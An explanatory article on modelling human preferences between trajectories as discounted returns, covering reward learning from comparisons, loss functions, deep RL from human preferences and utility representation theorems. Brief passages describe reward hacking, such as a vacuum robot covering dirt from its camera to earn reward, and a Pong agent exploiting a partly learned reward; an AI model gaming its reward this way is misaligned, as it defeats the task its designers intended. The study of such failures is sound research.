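# Modelling human preferences between trajectories as comparisons of discounted total reward

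## What does it mean to rank trajectories by discounted total reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training pushes it towards behaviour that collects as much reward as possible over time. Usually an engineer writes the rule that produces those numbers. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person instead says which of two stretches of the agent's behaviour is better, and an algorithm uses many such answers to work out how the agent should act.

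Learning how to act from a person's comparisons requires an assumption about how the person makes them. Most methods assume the return model, in which each step of behaviour has a hidden reward and the person ranks behaviour by the sum of these rewards, often with later steps counting for less than earlier ones.

### Trajectories and returns

The setting is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a task made up of successive decisions. It has a set of states (the situations the agent can be in, such as a car's position and speed) and a set of actions (such as braking or steering left). A distribution gives the probability of each start state, and a transition rule gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy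 gives the probability that the agent chooses each available action in each state.

An agent that follows a policy produces a trajectory, τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …), which is a sequence of states and actions that begins at a start state. A trajectory can end, as in a game of chess, or it may continue forever, as when a controller keeps a factory at the right temperature. A segment is a finite piece of a trajectory, such as a two-second clip, and can begin at any point in it.

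A reward function r gives a number to each step, written r(s, a), or r(s, a, s′) where the next state matters too. Such a reward is itself Markov, since it depends on the current step and on nothing earlier. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the weight of reward shrinks with time. Together they give the return of a trajectory:

G(τ) = Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) = r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

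Current work on preferences, such as *PB²* (2025) and *OPRIDE* (2026), uses the same formula. With γ = 1, the return is a plain sum. With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps later has about 35% of its original weight. One reason to discount is that endless trajectories can have infinite sums, which can't be ranked against each other. A reward of 1 at every step sums to infinity without discounting, but to 1/(1 − γ) = 10 with γ = 0.9. Discounting also makes early rewards count more than late ones, which may or may not be desirable. The partial return is the sum of rewards over a segment, undiscounted unless stated otherwise.

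### The ordering rule

In the hard form of the return model, a person prefers τ₁ to τ₂ exactly when G(τ₁) > G(τ₂), and is indifferent when the returns are equal. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012), described this inequality as an assumption of conventional reinforcement learning. Yu, Wu and Ke (2025), in *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control*, give the rule without a discount. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), a reward function "realizes" an ordering of fixed-length trajectories if their discounted returns from the start state fall in the same order.

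The rule uses only the order of the returns. Returns of 10 and 6 give the same answer as returns of 10 and 9.9, and doubling every reward changes no answers. Most practical methods use a noisy version, the Bradley-Terry model, in which the person is more likely to pick the trajectory with the higher return when the gap between the returns is larger.

Because returns are numbers, the hard rule also makes every pair of trajectories comparable and rules out cycles. If A is preferred to B and B is preferred to C, then A must be preferred to C.

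Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, state the rule only for trajectories that share a start state. When start states differ, a preference can be ambiguous. If a person prefers one chess game to another, and the player in the preferred game began a queen ahead, the preference might be for the play or for the head start. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) raised this ambiguity in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* and wrote that they knew of no algorithm that could handle it.

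The ranking of two trajectories can depend on the discount factor γ. Suppose trajectory A has rewards 0, 0, 10 and trajectory B has rewards 6, 0, 0. B's reward comes at the first step, so its return is 6 for any γ. A's reward comes two steps later, so its return is 10γ², which is greater than 6 only when γ is above about 0.775.

| γ | Return of A | Return of B | The rule prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
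| 1 | 10 | 6 | A |
| 0.9 | 8.1 | 6 | A |
| about 0.775 | 6 | 6 | neither |
| 0.7 | 4.9 | 6 | B |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 6 | B |

The rewards are the same in every row, but the order flips where 10γ² = 6, at γ of about 0.775. An ordering of trajectories therefore depends on both the reward function and the discount factor, so Muslimani and colleagues treat the pair (r, γ) as one object.

The example also hints at a difficulty for anyone working backwards from answers to rewards. A person who picks A may care about later steps almost as much as earlier ones. But the same person could have γ = 0.7 and value A's last step at 13 instead of 10, since 13 × 0.49 is 6.37, which still beats 6. One answer cannot separate these explanations. (Whether human comparisons should carry a discount at all is a further question.)

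### Why ask for comparisons?

Wirth and colleagues give four reasons why writing down a reward function and a discount factor by hand works badly in practice, even if the two are enough to rank every trajectory.

One problem is reward hacking, where the agent collects the reward without doing the job. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner earns its reward once all the dirt is gone, but it detects dirt only through a camera, so it can also earn the reward by covering the dirt up. Another problem is reward shaping. A reward often has to both define the goal and guide the agent towards it with smaller rewards along the way, and it's hard to balance the two. Eight years later, Yu and colleagues still name the need to fill both roles as what makes rewards difficult to design.

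The third difficulty is assigning rewards to events that the agent should avoid no matter what, such as the death of a patient in a simulated cancer treatment. The natural reward is minus infinity, but standard algorithms can't handle infinite values, so the designer has to choose a finite penalty. Fürnkranz and colleagues point to a medical study that used −60, and it's hard to see why that would be a better choice than −50 or −600. The last difficulty is trading off several objectives. The designer has to decide how much of one is worth how much of another, often without knowing, and ends up trying different weights until the behaviour looks acceptable.

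Comparing outcomes is easier for people than assigning numbers to them. As Fürnkranz and colleagues observe, a football fan knows that a corner is better than a throw-in and not as good as a goal, but would struggle to put numbers on the differences. The same paper gives the example of chess databases, where commentators have long marked moves on a scale from "blunder" to "excellent move" without saying what any mark is worth in games won.

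It is less clear how much of the original problem this solves. Wirth and colleagues write that preferences free the feedback from arbitrary reward values, from shaping and from trade-offs fixed in advance. That is true of the feedback, but under the return model an algorithm still has to turn it into numbers, and it will assign some finite penalty to the patient's death, just as the designer did. This penalty, however, is based on a person's judgements about whole courses of treatment. Wirth and colleagues rightly do not list reward hacking among the problems that preferences solve, since an agent can exploit mistakes in a learned reward as well as those in a written one.

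Recent evidence suggests that writing rewards by hand remains hard even for specialists. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, all with a master's degree or a doctorate, to tune the reward for Lunar Lander, a simple simulation in which a craft must land between two flags. The participants received eight ready-made reward features and only had to set the weights to match an expert's choices between 15 pairs of video clips. Five participants saw the return their weights gave to each clip. The other six also saw a single score for overall agreement with the expert.

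Agents trained on the rewards written by the five participants without the score landed on the pad in 20% of runs, against 63% for the six with it. The groups are too small, and the standard errors too large (18 to 20 percentage points), for the size of the gap to mean much. The amount of work involved is more informative. Participants changed their weights 50 times on average without the score and 44 times with it, even though this was a toy problem and the quantities to be weighted had already been chosen for them.

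### Early work

Preference-based methods took shape in 2011 and 2012, and not all of them began with returns. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) were thinking of swarms of small robots. A designer may know what the swarm should achieve without knowing what each robot should do, and so can neither write a reward for a single robot nor demonstrate the right behaviour. In the paper's method, the robot demonstrates a policy and an expert only has to rank it against earlier ones. An algorithm fits an estimate of policy quality to the rankings, and the robot uses the estimate to search for a better policy to show next. Akrour and colleagues wanted the whole process to need no more than a few dozen to a couple of hundred rankings.

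Their estimate of quality was a weighted sum of the fraction of time the robot spent in each cluster of sensor and motor readings. Since all demonstrations had the same length, this amounts to an undiscounted total reward divided by the number of steps, and the order of events does not affect it. A follow-up, *APRIL* (2012), describes the same loop with the expert comparing each new demonstration with the best earlier one.

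*Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (Cheng et al., 2011), presented at the same conference, introduced a first version of the framework that Fürnkranz and colleagues published in full a year later. The framework treats the return model as a special case and aims to be more general. People with several goals may find two trajectories incomparable because each is better in a different respect, and a single number per trajectory cannot represent this. Without such numbers, policies cannot be compared by their averages, so the framework uses a form of stochastic dominance. Roughly, one policy is better than another if, for every trajectory, it is at least as likely to produce that trajectory or a better one.

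Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli introduced comparisons of short clips in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012). They reasoned that an expert can often recognise good behaviour without being able to produce it, and that two brief clips are easier to compare than two full performances. Both clips in a pair started from the same state and ran for 10 steps, or for 300 in a bicycle simulator, which is a few seconds of riding. In their model, the expert has a target policy in mind and picks the clip closer to what that policy would have done, regardless of reward. A program built on this assumption gave the answers in their experiments, so the results show that the method works if experts judge this way, but not whether they do.

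The discounted sum came into common use a little later. In *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a preliminary survey from 2013, Wirth and Fürnkranz defined the utility of a sequence as a discounted sum over its steps, with the higher-utility sequence preferred. A utility function is any function that gives each trajectory a number whose order matches the preferences, and a return is a utility function that splits into rewards for single steps. The fuller 2017 survey uses the same sum. According to Muslimani and colleagues, most methods since then have followed the version that Christiano and colleagues published that same year, which uses total reward and noisy answers.

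### The person's ordering, the reward's ordering and the agent's objective

The return model connects three easily confused things: a person's ordering of trajectories, the ordering that a reward function and a discount factor induce, and the expected return that an agent maximises.

Wirth and colleagues treat the person's ordering of trajectories as the data. They remove the reward function from the Markov decision process and replace it with a probability, for each pair of trajectories, that the expert prefers one to the other. A reward function is then a hypothesis about the person. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) instead assumes a true reward that generates the preferences. The goal is still the usual cumulative return, and only what the learner observes is different. The two views lead to the same algorithms as long as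 some return fits the person's answers. If none does, only the first view allows for the person being right and the whole model being wrong.

The induced ordering is computed from the reward function, and it can agree with the person's ordering fully, partly or not at all. Muslimani and colleagues measure the agreement with a rank correlation. Leaving ties aside, they subtract the number of pairs on which the two orderings disagree from the number on which they agree, then divide by the total number of pairs. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for a complete reversal. If a person ranks both X and Y above Z, while the reward function ranks X above Z but Y below it, the score over those two pairs is 0.

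An agent chooses a policy rather than a trajectory, and chance in the world or in the policy can lead one policy to produce many different trajectories. The agent therefore maximises expected return, which is the average of the trajectories' returns weighted by their probabilities. Muslimani and colleagues illustrate this with a car. A safe drive has a return of 10, staying parked has 0, and a crash has −50. A policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so an agent with this reward function will choose it over staying parked.

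If the return of the crash is changed to −100, the order of the three trajectories stays the same, so a person who ranks safe driving first and crashing last agrees equally well with both versions. But the expected return of the risky policy is now 9 − 10 = −1, so the agent leaves the car parked. The agent's decision switches when the return of the crash is −90, and hard comparisons between these three trajectories can never show whether the person values a crash above or below that.

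## How is a reward function learned from such comparisons?

Learning runs the return model backwards. An algorithm starts from a person's answers and searches for rewards whose sums would produce them. Most methods repeat one loop, which Wirth and colleagues set out in general form in their 2017 survey:

1. The agent acts with its current policy, and the algorithm picks pairs of segments or whole trajectories from the results.
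2. A person says which item in each pair is better.
3. The algorithm scores both items with its current reward estimate r̂, by adding up the predicted rewards of their steps.
4. It turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that the person prefers the first item.
5. It adjusts r̂ to make the person's actual answers more probable. Usually it does so by minimising the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's answer, averaged over all answers.
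6. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to collect as much predicted reward as possible, and the loop starts again with the new behaviour.

### Linear rewards

The simplest reward to learn is a weighted sum of features. Features are numbers φ(s, a) that describe a step, such as a car's speed, and the unknown is a vector of weights θ. The reward is r(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a), and the weights factor out of the return:

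G(τ) = Σₜ γᵗ θ·φ(sₜ, aₜ) = θ·ψ(τ), where ψ(τ) = Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ)

The vector ψ(τ) holds the discounted total of each feature along the trajectory. An algorithm can compute it without knowing θ, so a preference for τ₁ over τ₂ becomes a linear constraint on the weights:

θ·(ψ(τ₁) − ψ(τ₂)) > 0

Suppose the features of a taxi ride are kilometres covered and sudden stops, with weights θ₁ and θ₂ and no discount. Ride X covers 10 km with 3 sudden stops, ride Y covers 6 km with 1, and ride Z covers 2 km with 1. If a passenger prefers Y to X, then −4θ₁ − 2θ₂ > 0, so a sudden stop lowers the reward by more than 2 km raise it. If the passenger also prefers X to Z, then 8θ₁ + 2θ₂ > 0, so a stop lowers the reward by less than 4 km raise it. Each answer rules out half of the possible weight vectors, and the two together leave a wedge in which any θ fits both answers.

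*Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann, 2016) took these constraints from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations by requiring the expert's policy to have a higher value than any other. Comparing trajectories is easier than comparing policies because a trajectory's feature totals are sums over steps that did happen, while a policy's are averages over everything that might happen and so depend on the transition rule.

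The paper names three weaknesses of using the constraints alone: a linear function may not fit the person's judgements, the difference between two returns can be positive but tiny, and many weight vectors may satisfy every constraint. To improve the fit, the paper uses one feature per state in small discrete tasks, where a linear function can then represent any reward on states, and hundreds of features centred on observed states in continuous tasks. It is also possible that no weight vector θ satisfies every constraint, because a person's answers may contradict each other.

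### What the losses do with a violated preference

A loss function replaces the yes-or-no constraint with a number to minimise. Let d = θ·(ψ(preferred) − ψ(other)), which is positive when the weights match the person's answer and negative when they violate it. Wirth and colleagues collected the losses in use up to 2017. The main ones differ most when d is negative. In the table, σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ) is the logistic function, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and all scale settings are 1. The last column gives the slope of the loss, which determines how strongly training corrects a violation.

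| Loss | Formula | d = 2 | d = −1 | d = −5 | Push on a violated preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0/1 | 1 if d ≤ 0, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | none |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − d) | 0 | 2 | 6 | constant |
| Piecewise linear | −d if d > 0, otherwise −2d | −2 | 2 | 10 | constant |
| Sigmoid | −log σ(d) | 0.13 | 1.31 | 5.01 | levels off at a constant |
| Probit | −log Φ(d) | 0.02 | 1.84 | 15.1 | keeps growing |

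The 0/1 loss counts violated answers, which is arguably what a designer cares about. But it is flat on both sides of zero, so it doesn't show an algorithm that improves θ in small steps which way to change θ. It also penalizes small and large violations equally, so it gives no basis for choosing which of two conflicting answers to violate.

The hinge loss is zero for any answer that the weights satisfy by a margin of at least 1, and it has the same slope for all others. The piecewise linear loss keeps falling as the margin widens, so it needs a cap on the weights, and its slope is twice as steep for violations. The probit loss grows fastest for large violations, roughly with the square of d, so one mistaken click that conflicts with the rest of the data can change the weights a lot.

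Wirth and colleagues describe the sigmoid shape as a way to saturate the effect of large differences. The probability σ(d) does flatten out in both directions, but its logarithm flattens out only for satisfied preferences. A badly violated preference therefore keeps influencing the learned reward function at nearly full strength, however little chance there is of satisfying it. Later work has tried to remove this property.

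The 2016 paper tested whether staying close to the 0/1 loss is worthwhile. One version mixed that loss with a small sigmoid term, so that satisfying one more answer always counted for more than widening the margins on the rest. It then drew samples of θ from the resulting distribution. Another version solved the piecewise linear problem as a linear program. Each run used roughly 15 to 40 comparisons. The linear program took under 0.1 seconds, against 80 to 150 seconds for the sampler. It did better in a small grid world and about as well at balancing a bicycle. At swinging up a pendulum it learned fastest at first, but one of the sampled versions overtook it. These results favour the linear program, but a computer answered every comparison correctly using a hidden true reward, and the losses differ most when some answers are wrong.

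### The Bradley-Terry likelihood

The sigmoid loss has become the standard, and it follows from a model of choice that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each item has a positive strength v, and item 1 beats item 2 with probability v₁/(v₁ + v₂). Returns can be negative, so the strength of a trajectory is the exponential of its return. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp G(τ₁) gives

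P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = exp G(τ₁) / (exp G(τ₁) + exp G(τ₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)) = σ(Δ), where Δ = G(τ₁) − G(τ₂)

Elo ratings in chess turn rating differences into chances of winning in the same way. The formula also describes a person who perceives each return with some random error and picks the one that seems larger, if the errors follow a skewed distribution called the Gumbel. If the errors are normally distributed, the result is the probit model instead.

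To fit the model, let μ = 1 if the person chose τ₁ and μ = 0 if they chose τ₂. Minus the logarithm of the probability of the answer is

L = −μ log σ(Δ) − (1 − μ) log(1 − σ(Δ))

The derivative of σ is σ(1 − σ), so the derivative of log σ(Δ) is 1 − σ(Δ), and that of log(1 − σ(Δ)) is −σ(Δ). Putting these together,

dL/dΔ = −μ(1 − σ(Δ)) + (1 − μ)σ(Δ) = σ(Δ) − μ

For a linear reward, Δ = θ·(ψ(τ₁) − ψ(τ₂)), and the chain rule gives

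∇L = (σ(Δ) − μ)(ψ(τ₁) − ψ(τ₂))

Training moves θ against this gradient, towards the features of the preferred trajectory, by an amount proportional to the model's error. This error is 0.02 if the model gave the person's answer a probability of 0.98, and 0.98 if it gave that answer a probability of 0.02.

A neural network follows the same rule, with the gradients of the summed predictions in place of the feature totals. Without a discount, the update pushes up the predicted reward of every step in the preferred segment equally, including steps that the person disliked or did not notice. Identifying which steps led to the preference is the temporal credit assignment problem, and the algorithm can solve it only by fitting many segments in which good and bad steps occur in different combinations.

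Trajectories A (rewards 0, 0, 10) and B (rewards 6, 0, 0) show how the noisy model differs from the hard rule. At γ = 1 their returns are 10 and 6, so P(A) = σ(4), or about 0.98. At γ = 0.7 the returns are 4.9 and 6, so P(B) = σ(1.1), or about 0.75. With these rewards, a single choice of A would rule out γ = 0.7 under the hard rule, whereas the noisy model only makes that choice about four times as likely at γ = 1 as at γ = 0.7.

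The noise term therefore lets a learner tolerate mistakes and contradictions. It also makes the size of the difference between returns matter. With returns of 10 and 6, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the person picks the better trajectory 98% of the time. With returns of 10 and 9.9, it predicts only 52%. How often people disagree with themselves or each other therefore helps indicate how far apart two returns are. Doubling every reward still leaves the ordering of trajectories unchanged, but it raises the 98% in the first example to 99.97%, so the scale of the reward now reflects how consistent the person is.

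This extra information is only as reliable as the assumption that errors become rarer as the gap in return grows, at exactly the rate the logistic function gives. People also make mistakes unrelated to the gap, such as pressing the wrong key.

### Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences

Early methods mostly relied on hand-made features and small tasks. This changed in 2017, when Christiano, Leike and colleagues replaced the weighted sum of features with a deep neural network and ran the loop on Atari games and simulated robots (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*).

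People watched two clips of 1 to 2 seconds each and chose the left one, the right one, "tie" or "can't tell". Each answer took 3 to 5 seconds. The score of a clip was the sum of its predicted rewards, without discounting, although the researchers add in a footnote that discounting would also be reasonable. They recorded a tie as μ = ½, which pulls the two sums towards each other. They discarded the "can't tell" answers, so pairs that people found incomparable had no effect on the reward.

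Clips came from the agent's own behaviour and usually began in different states, so one could look better because it started from a stronger position, as when a chess player starts a queen ahead. To address this, Christiano and colleagues told the people judging Atari clips to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, including how many lives it had left, and to judge only what happened in the clip.

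Their algorithm modifies the plain Bradley-Terry fit by training an ensemble of reward networks (three in most experiments), each on a different random resample of the answers, and averaging the networks' normalised outputs. It also uses the ensemble to choose which pairs to ask about, picking from a large number of candidates those on which the networks' predictions differ most.

The model also assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time, since their error rate does not fall to zero even when one clip is far better. The predicted probability becomes 0.9σ(Δ) + 0.05, which always lies between 0.05 and 0.95. This limits the effect of a wrong answer on training. At d = −5, the gradient of the loss with respect to d has magnitude 0.99 with the plain sigmoid and about 0.11 with the adjusted probability.

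On eight simulated robot tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, agents trained with 700 human answers per task nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Answers computed from the true reward worked somewhat better than human answers on most tasks. Depending on the task, a human answer was between half as useful as a computed one and equally useful. Human answers did clearly better on Ant, a four-legged robot. The instructions for Ant told people to prefer a robot that was standing upright, and this guided the agent better than the small upright bonus in the official reward.

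The method had more difficulty with Atari games. Christiano and colleagues collected 5,500 human answers for each of seven games. With computed answers, the method matched or came close to true-reward training on BeamRider and Pong, reached a similar level more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert, and never caught up on SpaceInvaders and Breakout. Training on human answers usually worked as well as training on computed ones, or slightly worse. On Qbert, the agent trained on human answers never completed the first level, perhaps because such short clips of the game are confusing. On the driving game Enduro, training on human answers worked better than training on the true reward with the same kind of algorithm. The true reward comes only from passing cars, which an agent rarely does by chance, whereas people also gave credit for getting closer to them.

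The wins on Ant and Enduro support the method but fit the return model poorly, because the agent apparently did better on both tasks when people gave credit for things that the official reward counts little or not at all. The robot results are also weak evidence about unspoken preferences, since the instructions came close to stating the reward. The instructions for the Hopper robot, for example, put movement to the right first and height second. A backflip demonstrates the method's purpose better, because no ready-made reward existed for it. One of the researchers taught it to the Hopper robot with 900 answers in under an hour. Each result with human answers on the robot tasks and games comes from a single run, so small differences between tasks mean little.

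Christiano and colleagues also tested the algorithm with parts removed. On some tasks, it performed worse when it chose questions by disagreement within the ensemble than when it chose them at random. It learned more from clips than from single frames. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better than fitting each clip's true total reward directly, probably because the size of those totals varied so much.

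Asking for all the comparisons at the start of training worked badly. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to win any, which led to endless rallies. The reward network had learned only part of the game from the early clips, and the agent then began to behave in ways those clips did not cover. Asking for comparisons regularly throughout training partly fixes this, because people see what the agent does with the current reward.

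### Scoring a reward by rank agreement

A low cross-entropy is hard to interpret, and it depends on the scale of the rewards. Muslimani and colleagues offered a simpler check in 2025: the rank correlation described earlier, which they call the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. With ties included, it is

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

where P is the number of pairs on which the two orderings agree, Q the number on which they are reversed, X₀ the number that only the reward function ties, and Y₀ the number that only the person ties. Muslimani and colleagues illustrate it with their driving example, where the reward function ranks a policy with a 10% chance of crashing above staying parked. If the person ranks these two the other way round and agrees on the other five pairs, the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. If a reward function agreed on four pairs and tied the other two,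 it would score 4/√(6 × 4), or about 0.82, so a tie costs less than a reversal.

The coefficient can be computed from a set of judgements, without knowing the true reward. In one study, 11 practitioners chose between two ready-made reward functions for a small grid world in which an agent must find food and water. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it. However, the "expert" ranking used to compute the coefficient came from the same measure of success that the study used to judge the agents, and a real expert's ranking may be a less reliable guide.

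It is unclear how many judgements the coefficient needs. In the grid world, scores from 12 ranked trajectories closely tracked scores from 1,200. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, found that a racing game required more. A language model wrote ten candidate reward functions per round, and the system trained agents only on the five that agreed best with earlier preferences from a model that can interpret video. The coefficient predicted that model's preferences between agents comfortably better than chance only when it was computed from about 100 earlier preferences. The main experiments never had more than 40, so Ma and colleagues concluded that filtering the reward functions this way had probably contributed little.

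The coefficient can also measure how well learned rewards match a known true one. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports that *PEBBLE*, a widely used method that follows Christiano and colleagues' approach, gets 0.88 on a running task but only 0.47 on a walking task and 0.35 on making a humanoid stand. The paper's own method, R4, scores highest on walking (0.72) and standing (0.63) but gets only 0.60 on running. A method that recovers the ordering well on one task can therefore do poorly on another.

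The coefficient is a count, so, like the 0/1 loss, it is flat between jumps. To train on it directly, Muslimani and colleagues introduced a smooth version, Soft-TAC, in 2026. Its loss for one answer is 1 − tanh(αd), where d is the return of the trajectory the person chose minus the return of the other, and α sets the steepness. If there are no ties, the average of tanh(αd) approaches the coefficient as α grows. Since tanh(x) = 2σ(2x) − 1, the loss equals 2(1 − σ(2αd)), which is twice the probability that a rescaled Bradley-Terry model gives to the wrong answer. The loss for one answer therefore cannot exceed 2, whereas cross-entropy uses the negative logarithm of the probability given to the person's choice and has no upper limit.

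In a small example from the paper, five items have feature values 0 to 4, and the algorithm must learn one weight w. Four comparisons correctly favour the higher value, and one wrongly favours 2 over 4. Under Soft-TAC, the wrong answer's effect on the gradient fades, and w rises to about 2.3. Under cross-entropy, the wrong answer continues to pull w down, and the gradient reaches zero at a w of about 0.53. Both weights are positive, so both rank all five items correctly. The reward has a smaller scale under cross-entropy because the wrong answer counts as evidence that the person is inconsistent.

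Muslimani and colleagues prove that label errors do not change which reward function is best under Soft-TAC if each answer is more likely to be right than wrong and some available reward function fits all the correct answers. The proof applies as α goes to infinity, but the experiments used α = 1. They compared Soft-TAC with plain cross-entropy, which leaves out Christiano and colleagues' assumption that 10% of answers are random. That assumption already reduces the influence of answers that the learned reward strongly contradicts.

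| Task and measure | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | Environment's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, runs that land on the pad | 70% | 50% | 100% |
| Reacher, final return | −23.3 | −30.6 | −3.5 |
| Hopper, final return | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 |
| Gran Turismo, fastest lap in seconds (lower is better) | 270.7 | 277.7 | 276.0 |

Chance could explain the differences between the two losses on the first three tasks, where both fall well short of the environment's own reward. The gap in Gran Turismo is clear. There, the algorithm learned only the weight on progress along the track, and the rest of the reward was fixed. Soft-TAC set this weight to about 7 and cross-entropy to about 0.5, yet the two rewards agreed with the preferences almost equally well, with coefficients of 0.97 and 0.965. Soft-TAC's cars went faster because progress outweighed the fixed parts of the reward, not because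 its reward ordered the trajectories better.

High agreement does not guarantee good behaviour either. The default reward for Lunar Lander has a coefficient of 0.62 with the expert's choices, yet agents trained on it landed on the pad every time. One practitioner's hand-tuned reward scored 0.68, but agents trained on it never landed there. The ten rewards learned with cross-entropy scored between 0.80 and 0.85, and their agents landed on the pad half the time. The coefficient measures how closely a reward matches the expert's ordering of the clips they saw, but training pushes the agent towards the highest predicted return it can reach, which may come from behaviour that none of the clips show.

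## What must a person's preferences be like for a discounted return to represent them?

Fitting a reward function to a person's answers always produces one, even when no return could have led to those answers. Whether any return can match a person's preferences is a separate mathematical question. Economists and computer scientists have answered much of it with representation theorems. These theorems show that if preferences satisfy certain conditions, called axioms, then a utility function of a certain form represents them. A few axioms guarantee only that the utility function assigns one number to each trajectory. Adding enough axioms makes that number a discounted sum of step rewards, but fewer preferences satisfy them all.

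Below, A ≻ B means the person prefers A to B, A ~ B means they are indifferent between the two, and A ≽ B means they either prefer A to B or are indifferent.

### One number per trajectory

Any ordering by returns satisfies the two most basic axioms, completeness and transitivity. Completeness means that, for any two trajectories, the person prefers one or likes both equally. Transitivity means that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C, which rules out cycles.

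These axioms guarantee that a utility function exists if the set of trajectories is countable, meaning that they can all be put in a numbered list, possibly an infinite one. We can build the function by giving the nth trajectory on the list a weight of 1/2ⁿ and defining U(τ) as the total weight of all trajectories worse than τ. If A ≻ B, then B and everything worse than B are worse than A, so U(A) > U(B). If A ~ B, the same trajectories are worse than each of them, so U(A) = U(B).

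*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) proves that the set of finite trajectories is countable if the sets of states and actions are countable. But a robot arm whose joint angles can be any real number has uncountably many trajectories, and so does a task that never ends, even if it has only two actions.

Completeness and transitivity do not guarantee that numbers can represent preferences over an uncountable set. Suppose a person rates each run of the robot arm by two real numbers between 0 and 1, safety and speed. They always prefer the safer run, however small the difference, and use speed only to break ties. Mathematicians call such preferences lexicographic, because dictionaries order words in the same way.

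No utility function represents these preferences. At each level of safety, the fastest run must have a higher utility than the slowest, so there is an interval between the two utilities. Intervals for different levels of safety cannot overlap, because every run at a higher level beats every run at a lower one. Each interval contains at least one fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as levels of safety. This is impossible because the fractions are countable, while the levels of safety are all the real numbers between 0 and 1, which are uncountable.

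The usual remedy is to assume continuity, which means that a strict preference still holds after small enough changes to either trajectory. Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that complete, transitive and continuous preferences over vectors of real numbers always have a utility function. Lexicographic preferences are not continuous. The person prefers a fast run to an equally safe slow one, but any increase in the slow run's safety, however small, reverses the preference.

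A scalar utility function can fail to exist even when every pair of trajectories is comparable, although Wirth and colleagues state otherwise in their 2017 survey. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can compare every pair, but no three numbers satisfy U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A). The survey's definition of a total order doesn't rule out such cycles, since it only requires that exactly one of the two strict preferences hold for each pair. The survey also allows continuous states, where the robot arm example shows that adding transitivity still doesn't guarantee a utility function.

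The missing continuity matters little in practice, because computers store trajectories with finite precision and so handle only countably many. The missing transitivity is more serious, because people's actual answers can form cycles. Even where the claim is true, it implies only that each whole trajectory can be given a number. That number need not split into rewards for single steps, so knowing one trajectory's utility may tell us nothing about another's.

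### Separability, stationarity and a constant discount

Economists arrived at the discounted sum by studying infinite streams of consumption, x = (x₀, x₁, x₂, …). *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (Koopmans, 1960) showed that a few simple postulates about such streams imply some preference for earlier benefits, so impatience need not be assumed separately. *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice* (Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker, 2008) gave a complete list of the conditions under which a person ranks streams by Σₜ γᵗ u(xₜ), where u is the utility of a single period. Two of these conditions are more important than the rest.

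One condition is separability of the first two periods, which means that a person's trade-off between them must not depend on what comes later. For example, if a person prefers that a delivery robot make (6, 0, 2, 2, …) deliveries in successive hours rather than (0, 10, 2, 2, …), they must also prefer (6, 0, 9, 9, …) to (0, 10, 9, 9, …).

The other is stationarity, which means that adding the same first period to two streams, and so delaying the rest of each by one period, doesn't change how the person ranks them. A person who prefers (6, 0, 2, 2, …) to (0, 10, 2, 2, …) must therefore also prefer (4, 6, 0, 2, 2, …) to (4, 0, 10, 2, 2, …).

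Separability allows utility to be a sum with one term for each period, and stationarity extends this from the first two periods to all later ones. Stationarity also fixes the weights. Suppose for simplicity that the value of an hour is proportional to the number of deliveries, and that hour t has weight wₜ. If another person is indifferent between (6, 0, 2, 2, …) and (0, 10, 2, 2, …), then 6w₀ = 10w₁, so w₁ = 0.6w₀. By stationarity, they remain indifferent when the same first hour is added to both sequences, as in (4, 6, 0, 2, 2, …) and (4, 0, 10, 2, 2, …). Then 6w₁ = 10w₂, so w₂ = 0.6w₁. Adding more shared hours at the start gives the same ratio for each later pair of weights. With w₀ = 1, the weights are therefore 1, 0.6, 0.36 and so on, or γᵗ with γ = 0.6.

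Someone who prefers $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days, but $100 today to $110 tomorrow, violates stationarity, because the first choice is the second with 100 days added before both options. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) describes a person who plans to wait for the $110 but changes their mind when day 100 arrives. According to Bleichrodt and colleagues, stationarity is empirically the most critical condition in Koopmans's model, and violations of it led economists to develop other forms of discounting.

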